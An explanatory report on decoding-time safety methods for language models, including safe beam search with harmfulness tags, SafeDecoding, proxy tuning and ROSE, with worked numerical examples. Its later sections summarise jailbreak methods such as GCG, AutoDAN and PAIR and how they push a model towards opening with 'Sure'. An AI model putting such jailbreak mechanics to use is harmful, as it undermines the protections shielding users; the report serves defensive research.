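# Decoding-time safety methods and whether they add protection to training-time safety

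## How does a language model choose its words, and where can safety be added?

A decoding-time safety method steers a language model away from harmful text while it generates an answer. The method changes only the rule for picking each next word and leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) as they are. Training-time safety shapes the weights, through the choice of training text or through extra training on refusals. Developers can use both. Experiments are needed to show whether the combination is safer than the training alone, and whether the decoding method has any effect without the training. Most of the direct evidence comes from one research group, centred on Carnegie Mellon University, and from models with 1.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

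### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that range from a single character to a whole word. For any text it receives, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts each score into a probability by dividing exp(score) by the sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

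A rule then uses those four numbers to pick one token and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end. Picking tokens this way is called decoding. Each token picked becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an early choice can shape the whole answer.

Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token, here "all". The same input therefore always yields the same output. Jurafsky and Martin report that the text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why practitioners avoid greedy decoding with large models. Another method is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that this method picks them often enough to produce strange sentences.

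Top-k sampling cuts off that tail. It keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. With k = 2 in the example, only "all" and "the" survive, with probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43. *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (2024) traces the method to work by Fan and colleagues in 2018. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a very small k makes the method close to greedy decoding, while a very large one lets degenerate text back in. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), one of the two main studies of safe beam search, Sam, Goyal and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 10 as their ordinary decoding method. They cut answers off after 256 tokens and averaged results over five samples, since random sampling can give different results each time.

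Beam search addresses another weakness of greedy decoding, which is that choosing the most probable token at every step doesn't guarantee the most probable text. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Checking every possible text is infeasible. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^40 different texts of ten tokens. As a compromise, beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam size. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible next token and keeps only the most probable results.

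The same chapter has a small example with a vocabulary of A, B, C and an end marker. Greedy decoding follows the left-hand path:

| Step | Greedy path | Probability so far | Alternative path | Probability so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.5 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | A B | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | A C | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| 3 | A B C | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 | A C B | 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 |
| 4 | A B C end | 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048 | A C B end | 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.054 |

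At step 2, token C is less probable than B, so greedy decoding discards it. Beam search with a beam size of two keeps both "A B" and "A C", assuming that no text with a different first token scores above 0.15 at that point. One step later, the text that starts with "A C" is more probable than the greedy text, 0.054 against 0.048, so beam search chooses it. Real implementations add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product of hundreds of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Both methods give the same ranking.

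Like greedy decoding, beam search involves no randomness. It works well for translation, where the input tightly constrains the output, but badly for open-ended conversation. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of chat systems have largely abandoned it. Safe beam search, which discards candidate texts with a high predicted risk of harm, is therefore built on a decoding method that most chat systems do not use.

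### The stages of a model's life

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, mostly from the web. At each position, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct token. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. Developers usually include safety data at this stage by pairing harmful requests with refusals. Jurafsky and Martin describe a further stage, preference alignment, in which people choose the better of two answers and training pushes the model towards it.

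The experiments on safe beam search use a shorter version of this training process. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They then instruction-tuned all the models on a mixture of ordinary chat data and safety data, with refusals making up roughly a tenth. Even the comparison model, pretrained on raw web text, received this safety tuning. A "standard" model after instruction tuning in these studies has therefore had some safety training, but no safety pretraining.

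The group published its model's weights under the name SafeLM. locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the weights of the base model, which was pretrained on 600 billion tokens. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller dataset for their own purposes.

Safety pretraining moves safety work into the first stage. Maini and colleagues had classifiers score web text for harm on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and used the scores to decide what to do with each text. Their measures were these:

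- Filtering keeps text with a high harm score out of the training data.
- Rewriting turns moderately harmful text (scores 1 to 3) into versions that keep the facts and explain the danger, for instance as a podcast script or a conversation between parent and child.
- Refusal dialogues take the most harmful text (scores 4 and 5) and recast it as a conversation in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives reasons.
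- Moral education texts turn those dialogues into articles of the kind found on educational websites, so that the lesson also appears outside conversations.
- Harmfulness tags are copies of one special token, which the researchers inserted at random positions in harmful text, up to 5% of its length, and never in safe text.

Unlike the rest, the tags have a second use after training. A model that has seen the tag only alongside harmful text should give it a higher probability when the text so far is harmful. A decoding method can read this "tag probability" at every step of generation, with one extra check of the model's output, and act on it. Tagging also conflicts with filtering, since a passage has to stay in the training data for the model to learn from its tags.

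### Where safety can act at run time

Once a model is in use, an operator can add protection at three points. Before generation, the operator can check the prompt and reject harmful requests. During generation, the operator can change which tokens the model produces. After generation, the operator can check the answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, can check both prompts and answers.

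Decoding-time safety methods act at the middle point, while the model is writing its answer. Unlike a check on the prompt, steering can respond to what the model actually writes, which may be harmful even when the request looks harmless, or innocent when the request looks alarming. It can also, in principle, replace a bad continuation with a better one, whereas a check on the finished answer can only block the text or start over. Protection that lasts through the whole answer is useful because safety training may not provide it. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that safety training after pretraining often affects little more than the first few tokens of a response, so that an attacker who gets past them faces little resistance afterwards.

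System prompts, which are instructions that an operator places before the user's text without showing them to the user, are a borderline case. Jurafsky and Martin mention that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes a line about not helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like decoding-time methods, system prompts influence the output without changing the model's weights. But they change the text the model reads and leave the rule for picking tokens the same, so this report does not count them as a decoding-time method.

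### Measuring harm and its price

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge rates as harmful, so a lower ASR means a safer model. Despite the name, many tests use plain harmful questions with no trickery. Base models need a different test because they do not reliably answer requests. Maini and colleagues tested them by writing the beginnings of harmful texts and measuring how often the model continued them with more harmful text.

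The judge is nearly always another language model. Both studies used the classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), which also provides a collection of harmful requests. Its criteria exclude vague or very short answers and text that merely discusses the harmful act, but include answers that add warnings to real harmful content. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges with ground-truth labels and found that the HarmBench judge wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless cases. Many of these errors were on 100 benign examples chosen to test for such mistakes. An ASR of a few per cent from such a judge is therefore hard to trust. Comparisons between two models are more reliable, provided the judge errs about equally often on both.

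ASR also depends on what is counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a percentage refers to single answers or to requests with at least one harmful answer among several attempts. If a model answers every request five times and gives exactly one harmful answer each time, its ASR is 20% by the first count and 100% by the second. Sam and colleagues average over their samples, which is the first count, but the second matters more to a persistent attacker who can ask again.

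A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so both studies measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues used 300 requests that sound harmful but are not, and Sam and colleagues used everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. In both cases, the language model GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of partial and full refusals. Unhelpful compliance also matters when the decoding method changes, because the HarmBench judge classifies vague text as safe, so a method that garbles the output would lower the ASR without refusing anything.

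Safety tuning can weaken after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data by someone who isn't trying to break the model. The two studies used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for this training. Maini and colleagues found that the ASR of their standard model was close to zero after safety tuning but nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training, while their safety-pretrained models lost much less of their safety. They take this as a sign that the earlier safety tuning was superficial. A model that looks safe on release may therefore be noticeably less safe after a customer has adapted it, and an extra layer at decoding time would have the most room to help in this setting.

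### Two senses of the question

Whether decoding-time safety "works" involves two questions, and it helps to lay out the four combinations of training and decoding, each of which is called an arm in an experiment.

| | Ordinary decoding | Safe decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the safety training | *a* | *b* |
| With the safety training | *c* | *d* |

A decoding method *adds protection* if it lowers the attack success rate of a safety-trained model from *c* to *d* at equal helpfulness. It *works alone* if it lowers the rate of a model without safety training from *a* to *b*, also at equal helpfulness. The helpfulness condition excludes methods that reduce harm by refusing requests or producing garbled text.

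Neither property implies the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that safe decoding takes an untrained model from 40% to 20%, while a trained model stays at 10% with or without it. The method works alone but adds nothing to the training, perhaps because the training already blocks every request that the decoding would have caught. Now suppose instead that the untrained model stays at 40% and the trained one falls from 10% to 5%. One would expect this second pattern if the decoding method relies on something that only the training supplies. Safe beam search could show this pattern because it uses the probability of a tag, which is meaningless in a model that has never seen the tag. Arm *b* is therefore impossible for this method unless someone teaches the tag to an otherwise untrained model.

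## How does safe beam search work?

Safe beam search uses a model trained to predict the harmfulness tag in harmful text. During decoding, the search drops the candidates with the highest tag probability.

### Teaching the model the tag

The tag reads "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it into harmful text at random, with a 5% probability before each word after the first. Harmful text therefore has one tag for every twenty words on average.

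Locuslab's published chat model, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, according to its model page. A full sequence of harmful text would therefore contain about 100 tags, usually between 80 and 120. But the page doesn't mention tags, and the name of the model file lists only rephrasing, refusals and moral education, so safe beam search may not work with these weights.

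The tag requires no change to the training objective. As Sam and colleagues explain, it is ordinary text that the model learns to predict like any other token. From tagged text, the model learns that a tag often follows harmful text. Because it must also predict the words after each tag, it learns that harmful text follows a tag. Safe beam search uses only the first association.

Because the tags appear at random positions in harmful documents, the model has to estimate at every position whether the text so far is harmful, and the decoding procedure needs this estimate at every step. If each harmful document had a single tag at the beginning, the model would learn to predict the tag only there, before it had any text to judge. Maini and colleagues also expected the repeated tags to help the model form distinct internal representations of safe and harmful text.

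Instruction tuning could undo some of this. Ordinary chat data contain no tags, so training on them makes the model less likely to produce tags in any context. To counter this, Maini and colleagues tagged a tenth of the completions from WildGuardMix, one of the safety datasets in their tuning mixture, and kept the rest of the mixture the same as for the other models. Benign fine-tuning on school mathematics is likely to lower the tag's probability again, because mathematics problems contain no harmful text and hence no tags.

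### The decoding procedure

The procedure takes a prompt, a beam size *k*, the tag and the model. In the steps below, *f*(*x* | *y*) is the probability the model gives to token *x* after the text *y*.

1. Start with a single beam that contains only the prompt. Its log-probability is 0, which is the logarithm of 1, since the prompt is given.
2. For each beam *y*, take the *N* most probable next tokens.
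3. Append each of these tokens *x* to *y* to form a candidate *y′*. The candidate's log-probability is that of *y* plus log *f*(*x* | *y*).
4. Run the model on *y′* and record the tag probability, *f*(tag | *y′*).
5. Pool the candidates from all beams and discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
6. Of the remaining candidates, keep the *k* with the highest log-probabilities. These are the beams for the next step.
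7. Repeat from step 2 until the text is finished, then return the beam with the highest log-probability.

Ordinary beam search is the same procedure without steps 4 and 5. The look-ahead in step 4 reads the tag's probability without adding the tag to the text. Step 6 does not use that probability, so it treats a candidate that was nearly cut the same as one that the model rated entirely safe.

Sam and colleagues ran the search with 10 beams for 256 tokens, and they say their settings are identical to those of the original study. The pseudocode does not specify *N*. If *N* is 10, for example, the ten beams produce 100 candidates, the safety cut removes 50, and the selection by probability keeps 10 of the remaining 50. Ordinary beam search would run the model only on the 10 texts it keeps, but safe beam search runs it on all 100 candidates because it needs a tag probability for each.

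The choice of *N* affects safety as well as speed. With *N* = 2, the search always continues from a single beam, because each step produces two candidates and the cut removes one. A small *N* also limits the alternatives, since the first word of a refusal becomes a candidate only if it is among the *N* most probable tokens, regardless of its tag probability.

Like ordinary beam search, safe beam search always gives the same answer to the same request, so Sam and colleagues report a single result instead of an average. For repeated identical requests, the attack success rate is the same whether it is counted by answer or by request. An attacker gains nothing by sending the same words again but can still rephrase them.

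### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the search has four candidates and a beam size of two. Candidates A and B begin to comply, while C and D lead towards a refusal. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Log-probability | Probability | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | Safe beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.045 | keeps | discards |
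| B | −1.4 | 0.25 | 0.040 | keeps | discards |
| C | −2.1 | 0.12 | 0.004 | discards | keeps |
| D | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.001 | discards | keeps |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and B because they are the most probable. Safe beam search discards them because they have the two highest tag probabilities, and continues the answer from C and D. With only four candidates, discarding two leaves exactly two, so both are kept regardless of their probability. In a real search with dozens of candidates, safe beam search would keep the most probable of those that remain.

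All four candidates follow the same harmful request, so the tag probabilities can differ only if the model has learned to base them on the request and the answer together. The refusal dialogues in the pretraining data should help because they count as safe text, so harmful requests followed by a refusal appear without tags.

Now suppose that all four candidates comply with the request, and that their tag probabilities are 0.046, 0.044, 0.042 and 0.040. Safe beam search again discards A and B and keeps C and D, although C and D are almost as risky. This happens because it compares the candidates only with each other and always keeps half of them. It has no step that makes it stop or refuse when every candidate is bad, so it can choose a safe continuation only if the model generates one.

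The opposite case arises with harmless requests. If the tag probabilities are 0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001, all four candidates are safe, yet the search still discards A and B, the two most probable. This probably does limited damage to the text when there are many candidates. Suppose the tag probabilities rank harmless candidates at random. With 100 candidates, each has an even chance of surviving, and the chance that a single step removes all ten of the most probable is about 1 in 1,700. A good continuation would nearly always remain, but the search would keep moving away from the model's most probable wording.

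With a relative cut, whether a candidate survives also depends on the other candidates. If the table included two more improbable candidates, E and F, with tag probabilities of 0.046 and 0.047, the search would have six candidates and discard the three riskiest, F, E and A. B would survive and, being more probable than C and D, become the leading beam. B complies with the harmful request, but it would stay in the search because E and F, which had no chance of being chosen, are riskier and would fill two of the three discarded places.

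A fixed threshold would avoid these problems. For example, the search could drop every candidate with a tag probability above 0.02 and refuse if none is left. But the tag's probability is poorly suited to a threshold because of how the tag is added to the training data.

### What the tag probability measures

The following is derived from the insertion procedure, not from experiments. It describes an ideal predictor, a model whose probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data.

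Let *r* be the insertion rate, here 0.05. If a text is harmful, the next token is a tag with probability *r*. If it is safe, the next token is never a tag. A predictor that doesn't know which kind of text it has in front of it must weigh the two cases:

P(tag | text) = *r* × P(harmful | text) + 0 × P(safe | text) = *r* × P(harmful | text)

The tag probability is therefore the probability of harm multiplied by *r*, so it can never exceed 0.05. A tag probability of 0.045 corresponds to a 90% probability that the text is harmful. For the other candidates in the table, dividing by 0.05 gives 80% for B, 8% for C and 2% for D. In the version of the example where every candidate complied, the two survivors had an 84% and an 80% probability of being harmful.

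"Harmful" here means that the classifiers would have scored the text as harmful. Maini and colleagues preferred strict classifiers, which catch more harmful text but also flag some harmless passages, and the tag reproduces those mistakes. The tag also depends on how the classifiers define harm. Sam and colleagues describe their definition of harm as broad, covering toxicity and general harms, and expect that biological weapons and cybersecurity would need additional work. The derivation gives no reason to trust the tag probability for text unlike anything in the training data, tagged or untagged.

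#### The effect of missing tags

An answer in progress normally contains no tags, which is evidence that the answer is safe. In training, a harmful text of *n* tokens has no tags with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, while a safe text never has any. By Bayes' rule, *n* tokens without a tag multiply the odds of harm by (1 − *r*)^*n*. For 100 tokens and *r* = 0.05, this factor is about 0.006.

The table shows a growing text whose wording alone would imply odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmful. These odds are assumed to stay the same as the text grows, to isolate the effect of length.

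| Untagged tokens | Factor 0.95^*n* | Odds of harm | Probability of harm | Tag probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 0.0495 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 35 | 97% | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 7.6 | 88% | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.59 | 37% | 0.018 |
| 256 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.00001 |

In the training data, a harmful text of 100 tokens almost always contains a tag. When none has appeared, an ideal predictor assigns more probability to the text being safe but alarmingly worded. A threshold of 0.02 would therefore catch the text in the table after 50 tokens but miss it after 100, although its wording is just as harmful. If training placed tags only in answers, as the instruction-tuning data may have done, only the answer's tokens count towards *n*.

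Ranking the candidates avoids this weakness. All unfinished candidates at a given step have the same length, so the missing tags multiply their odds by the same factor. The candidate with the more harmful wording still has the higher tag probability, so the cut removes the same half as before.

The relative differences between candidates grow as untagged tokens accumulate. If the wording of two candidates implies odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, their tag probabilities with no untagged tokens are 0.0495 and 0.045, a ratio of 1.1. After 256 untagged tokens, both probabilities are tiny, but the first is eleven times the second. Splitting the candidates into halves, which looked crude in the worked example, therefore suits this signal better than a threshold would.

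Real models are not ideal predictors, which could help or hurt the method. The predictions of a model with 1.7 billion weights may depend mainly on the last few sentences and only slightly on missing tags. Its tag probabilities would then fall more slowly with length, and a threshold would work better than the table suggests. The model might also estimate very small probabilities inaccurately, which would make the ranking noisy late in a long answer. One could test this by removing the tags from long harmful texts and recording the tag probability throughout.

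#### Where the cut can go wrong

Even with an ideal predictor, two details of the procedure could lead the search to keep the wrong candidates. The first is where the tags appear. The pseudocode in *Safety Pretraining* inserts them between words, whereas Sam and colleagues describe a 5% chance at each token position. Many words consist of several tokens, so if tags appear only between words, a candidate that stops partway through a word has a tag probability near zero, however harmful it is. The cut would then favour that candidate until the word is complete.

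The tag can also become a candidate itself. A probability of up to 0.05 is high for a single token, so the tag will often be among the *N* most probable tokens in harmful text, and the pseudocode has no rule to exclude it. Because the insertion procedure never places two tags in a row, a second tag has almost no probability right after the first, and a candidate that ends in a tag passes the safety cut. One word later, its tag probability rises to the maximum of 0.05, because tags appear only in harmful text, and the search will probably discard it. Tags still get through in practice, and Sam and colleagues needed a separate category, "shortcircuit", for answers that end because the model has produced the tag.

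#### Ranking, calibration and foresight

Sam and colleagues suspect that safe beam search benefits when tagging starts at the beginning of pretraining because the model then forms "well-calibrated associations" between the tag and harmful text. In the derivation, however, the cut uses only the order of the candidates, so the model needs to rank harmful text above safe text, but its probabilities don't need to match the actual frequencies, as calibration requires. A model whose tag probabilities were all half of what they should be would discard the same texts.

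Their other evidence does concern ranking. They trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations, using 500 safe and 500 harmful texts, and tested how well it separated the two groups. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random safe one. The classifiers did best on models that had seen tags from the start of pretraining. This only partly supports the explanation, because safe beam search has to rank candidates that often differ only in their last token, which is harder than separating unrelated texts as the classifiers did.

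Safe beam search also assumes that the text so far predicts what will come next. The tag probability rates what the model has already written, including the newest token, so it helps the search only if a slightly suspicious beginning tends to lead to a harmful ending. Evidence from a different signal makes this plausible. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) used a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations during generation, to score the safe beginnings of answers. It generated eight continuations from each beginning and found that the continuations became steadily less safe as the score rose.

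The same researchers simulated a decoding method with a relative cut like that of safe beam search. They sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens from each safe beginning, 384 in all, and removed the highest-scoring fraction. Usefully, this fraction can be adjusted, whereas safe beam search always removes half. The candidates also differ by 64 tokens instead of one, which gives the signal much more text to distinguish them by.

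### How often to insert the tag

The derivation makes it easy to calculate the trade-off in choosing an insertion rate. A higher rate gives the model more examples of the tag, raises the maximum tag probability, and makes missing tags stronger evidence of safety, but it also interrupts the harmful text more often.

| Insertion rate | Highest possible tag probability | Average gap between tags | Factor on the odds of harm after 100 untagged tokens |
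| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.03 | 33 tokens | 0.048 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 20 tokens | 0.0059 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 10 tokens | 0.00003 |

Maini and colleagues tested these three rates, each combined with the rewritten texts, refusal dialogues and moral education texts. The 5% rate gave the lowest attack success rate. They explain this result as a balance between keeping the tags sparse and making the training signal strong enough.

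The preprint names 5% as the best of the three insertion rates but doesn't give their attack success rates, so it is hard to say how much the choice matters. The difference could be large or within the judge's error. It is also unclear why 5% is better. Tags can alter how the model represents harmful text, which changes its behaviour under any decoding method, and they can make the ranking in safe beam search more or less accurate. A single attack success rate for each insertion rate doesn't separate these effects. The decay in the last column is unlikely to be the explanation if the search works as the derivation implies, since it doesn't affect the ranking of equally long candidates.

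### Earlier uses of special tokens

Marking the quality of pretraining text with special tokens goes back at least to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. A long-standing advocate of safety pretraining calls it the seminal paper on the approach in the forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM*. Korbak and colleagues scored passages of training text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" token before each one. They then generated text by prompting the model with the "good" token. According to Sam and colleagues' summary, this led to lower toxicity than fine-tuning did, in models with about 100 million weights.

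Korbak's model reads the token and writes accordingly, while a model under safe beam search writes first and the search then checks how probable the token has become. For an ideal predictor, the two are closely related. Bayes' rule gives, for a text *y* and a possible next token *x*:

P(*x* | *y*, good) ∝ P(*x* | *y*) × P(good | *y*, *x*)

Starting from the "good" token is therefore equivalent to multiplying the probability of each next token by the probability that the resulting text is good. If the probability of being good is one minus the probability of harm, the products for the four candidates in the worked example are 0.037 for A, 0.0493 for B, 0.113 for C and 0.0488 for D. C ranks first, and B ranks just above D because its wording is much more probable. Safe beam search instead removes B for being in the riskier half and keeps D, which is less fluent but much safer.

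Later researchers added special tokens during fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain and colleagues trained models to begin each answer with a token that marks it as a refusal or an ordinary response. An operator can make the model refuse more or less often by adjusting the probability of the refusal token. The adjustment applies once per answer, when the model chooses this first token.

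In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model to produce a "red flag token", at any point in its response, whenever it generates harmful content. Ordinary safety training drastically changes how a model responds to a harmful request, from answering to refusing. They wanted to avoid this because they think it harms the model's abilities and leaves it open to attacks that make an agreeable first word likely. A model with a red flag token can keep its normal way of writing and add a warning.

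The harmfulness tag has the same function as the red flag token, but Maini and colleagues introduce it during pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did with theirs. Maini and colleagues argue that a tag added only in fine-tuning is too superficial to survive further training. This claim is relevant to whether a decoding method can work without safety pretraining.

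## How can a second set of probabilities steer the first?

Safe beam search discards risky candidates without changing the model's probabilities. Some other decoding-time methods compute a second set of next-token probabilities, from another model or from the same model with a different prompt, and use it to change the first set so that harmful tokens become less likely. These methods need no harmfulness tag, so researchers can test them on existing models without repeating the pretraining.

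### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined a model's token probabilities during jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. When a jailbreak succeeds, a word such as "Sure" is by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which begin typical refusals ("As an AI..."), are still among the top alternatives. Raising their probability enough would turn the answer into a refusal.

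SafeDecoding uses an anchor model, a copy of the main model with extra safety training, to determine how much to raise them. Xu and colleagues put together 36 harmful requests, had the main model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to select the refusals. Fine-tuning the copy on these refusals, 72 at most, took less than a minute. They avoided public safety datasets because training on other people's wording can shift the copy's first tokens so far that the two models no longer favour the same words.

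At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Run both models on the text so far and rank the tokens by probability in each.
2. Take the top *k* tokens from both rankings, using the smallest *k* for which the two lists share at least *c* tokens. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
3. Give each candidate the score *p* + α(*p′* − *p*), where *p* is its probability in the main model and *p′* its probability in the anchor model.
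4. Rescale the scores to sum to one and choose a token.
5. After *m* tokens, continue with the main model alone.

Xu and colleagues set *c* = 5, α = 3 and *m* = 2. An α of 0 would give the main model's probabilities, and an α of 1 would give the anchor's. With α = 3, the score is 3*p′* − 2*p*, which goes well beyond the anchor's probabilities in the direction of its safety training.

Suppose a jailbreak has made "Sure" the most probable opening. The probabilities below are invented.

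| Token | Main model, *p* | Anchor model, *p′* | Score, 3*p′* − 2*p* | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Here | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.13 | 0 |
| I | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| As | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Negative scores cannot be probabilities, so the last column sets them to zero before rescaling. Greedy decoding doesn't need this adjustment and picks "I".

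The method needs a second step because an answer that starts with "I" could still continue as "I can show you how". If the main model gives "can" a probability of 0.40 and "cannot" 0.30, while the anchor gives them 0.02 and 0.90, the scores are −0.74 for "can" and 2.10 for "cannot". The answer therefore begins "I cannot", and the main model writes the rest without the anchor.

In this example's first step, "I" overtakes "Sure" once α exceeds 0.6. The larger value matters when the jailbreak partly works on the anchor model too. Suppose the anchor gives "Sure" 0.50 and "I" only 0.35. Both models then give "Sure" the higher probability, but with α = 3 the scores are −0.10 for "Sure" and 0.95 for "I". The method refuses because the extra safety training moved the probabilities towards a refusal, though not far enough for the anchor to refuse on its own.

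### How much of this is the decoding?

The anchor model has had safety training, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that the decoding step is responsible. To check this, Xu and colleagues ran the necessary comparison on Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety training. Their jailbreaks included GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request; AutoDAN, which develops prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt; and DeepInception, a fixed template. MT-Bench measures helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10.

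| Vicuna's defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 6.70 |
| Anchor model answers alone | 8% | 8% | 18% | 0% | 3.46 |
| Anchor model checks the prompt | 30% | 70% | 8% | 98% | – |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6.63 |

The anchor model alone accounts for most of the fall in attack success. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each had 50 test requests, so the difference between 8% and 4% is two requests. The anchor model is less helpful because it also refuses harmless prompts, but SafeDecoding recovers nearly all of the lost helpfulness. The decoding step therefore contributes mainly by making crude safety training usable. The anchor model was much less effective when used to filter prompts, except against PAIR.

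It is not obvious why helpfulness recovers, but the shared list may keep out the anchor's needless refusals. The main model ranks refusal words low when a request is harmless, so they may not make the list. If the anchor's preferred opening does make the list, it always overrides the main model's at α = 3. Even then, the main model generates everything after the second token, so it can return to a helpful answer.

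On Llama 2 Chat, which had much more safety training, SafeDecoding reduced attack success from 32% to 0% for GCG, from 18% to 4% for PAIR and from 10% to 0% for DeepInception. The other jailbreaks succeeded at most 2% of the time even without SafeDecoding. These reductions are evidence that SafeDecoding adds protection to a safety-trained model, although the anchor's extra training also helped. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.38 to 6.07 on MT-Bench. Results were weaker on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model. Attack success on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, fell only from 90% to 66%, and DeepInception still succeeded every time.

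### Proxy tuning, ROSE and SafeInfer

SafeDecoding requires a safety-tuned copy of the main model, which is expensive to make and run when the main model is large. Proxy tuning uses two small models instead, one tuned and one untuned. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add the difference between the two to the scores of a large untuned model, before softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

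new score = *s*(large) + *s*(small, tuned) − *s*(small, untuned)

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, adding scores multiplies the probabilities. The new probability of a token is proportional to its probability in the large model times the ratio *p*(small, tuned) / *p*(small, untuned). Suppose the large model gives "Sure" 0.80 and "I" 0.05, the small untuned model gives them 0.70 and 0.10, and the small tuned model gives them 0.05 and 0.80. The products are 0.057 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "I", so "I", which begins the refusal, is now about seven times as probable as "Sure". Where tuning did not change the small model's probabilities, the ratio is 1 and the large model's probabilities stay the same.

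Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to steer the untuned 13-billion and 70-billion versions. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model continues a list of hateful statements with more of the same, the share of toxic outputs fell from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13-billion model and from 67.4% to zero for the 70-billion model. The small tuned model also scored zero by itself, but it was less capable than the steered 70-billion model, solving 23.0% of a set of school mathematics problems against 32.0%. The safety signal comes from the small model's ordinary chat tuning, so steering with it also changes style and format.

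The three models must share a vocabulary, since the method adds scores token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting every model's predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text. A pair of small models from the unrelated OLMo 2 family could then steer Llama 3.1, and the combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

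ROSE, short for reverse prompt contrastive decoding, needs no second model at all. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the same model twice at every step, once with its normal system prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt that tells it to be unhelpful and unsafe. They then subtract part of the second set of scores from the first:

new score = *s*(normal prompt) − α × *s*(reverse prompt)

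The method divides each token's *p*(normal) by its *p*(reverse)^α. For example, after a harmful request, "Sure" might have a probability of 0.60 with the normal prompt and 0.90 with the reverse prompt, while "I" has 0.30 and 0.01. With α = 0.5, the value Zhong and colleagues chose for generating text, "Sure" scores 0.63 and "I" scores 3.0, so the model starts with "I" and refuses.

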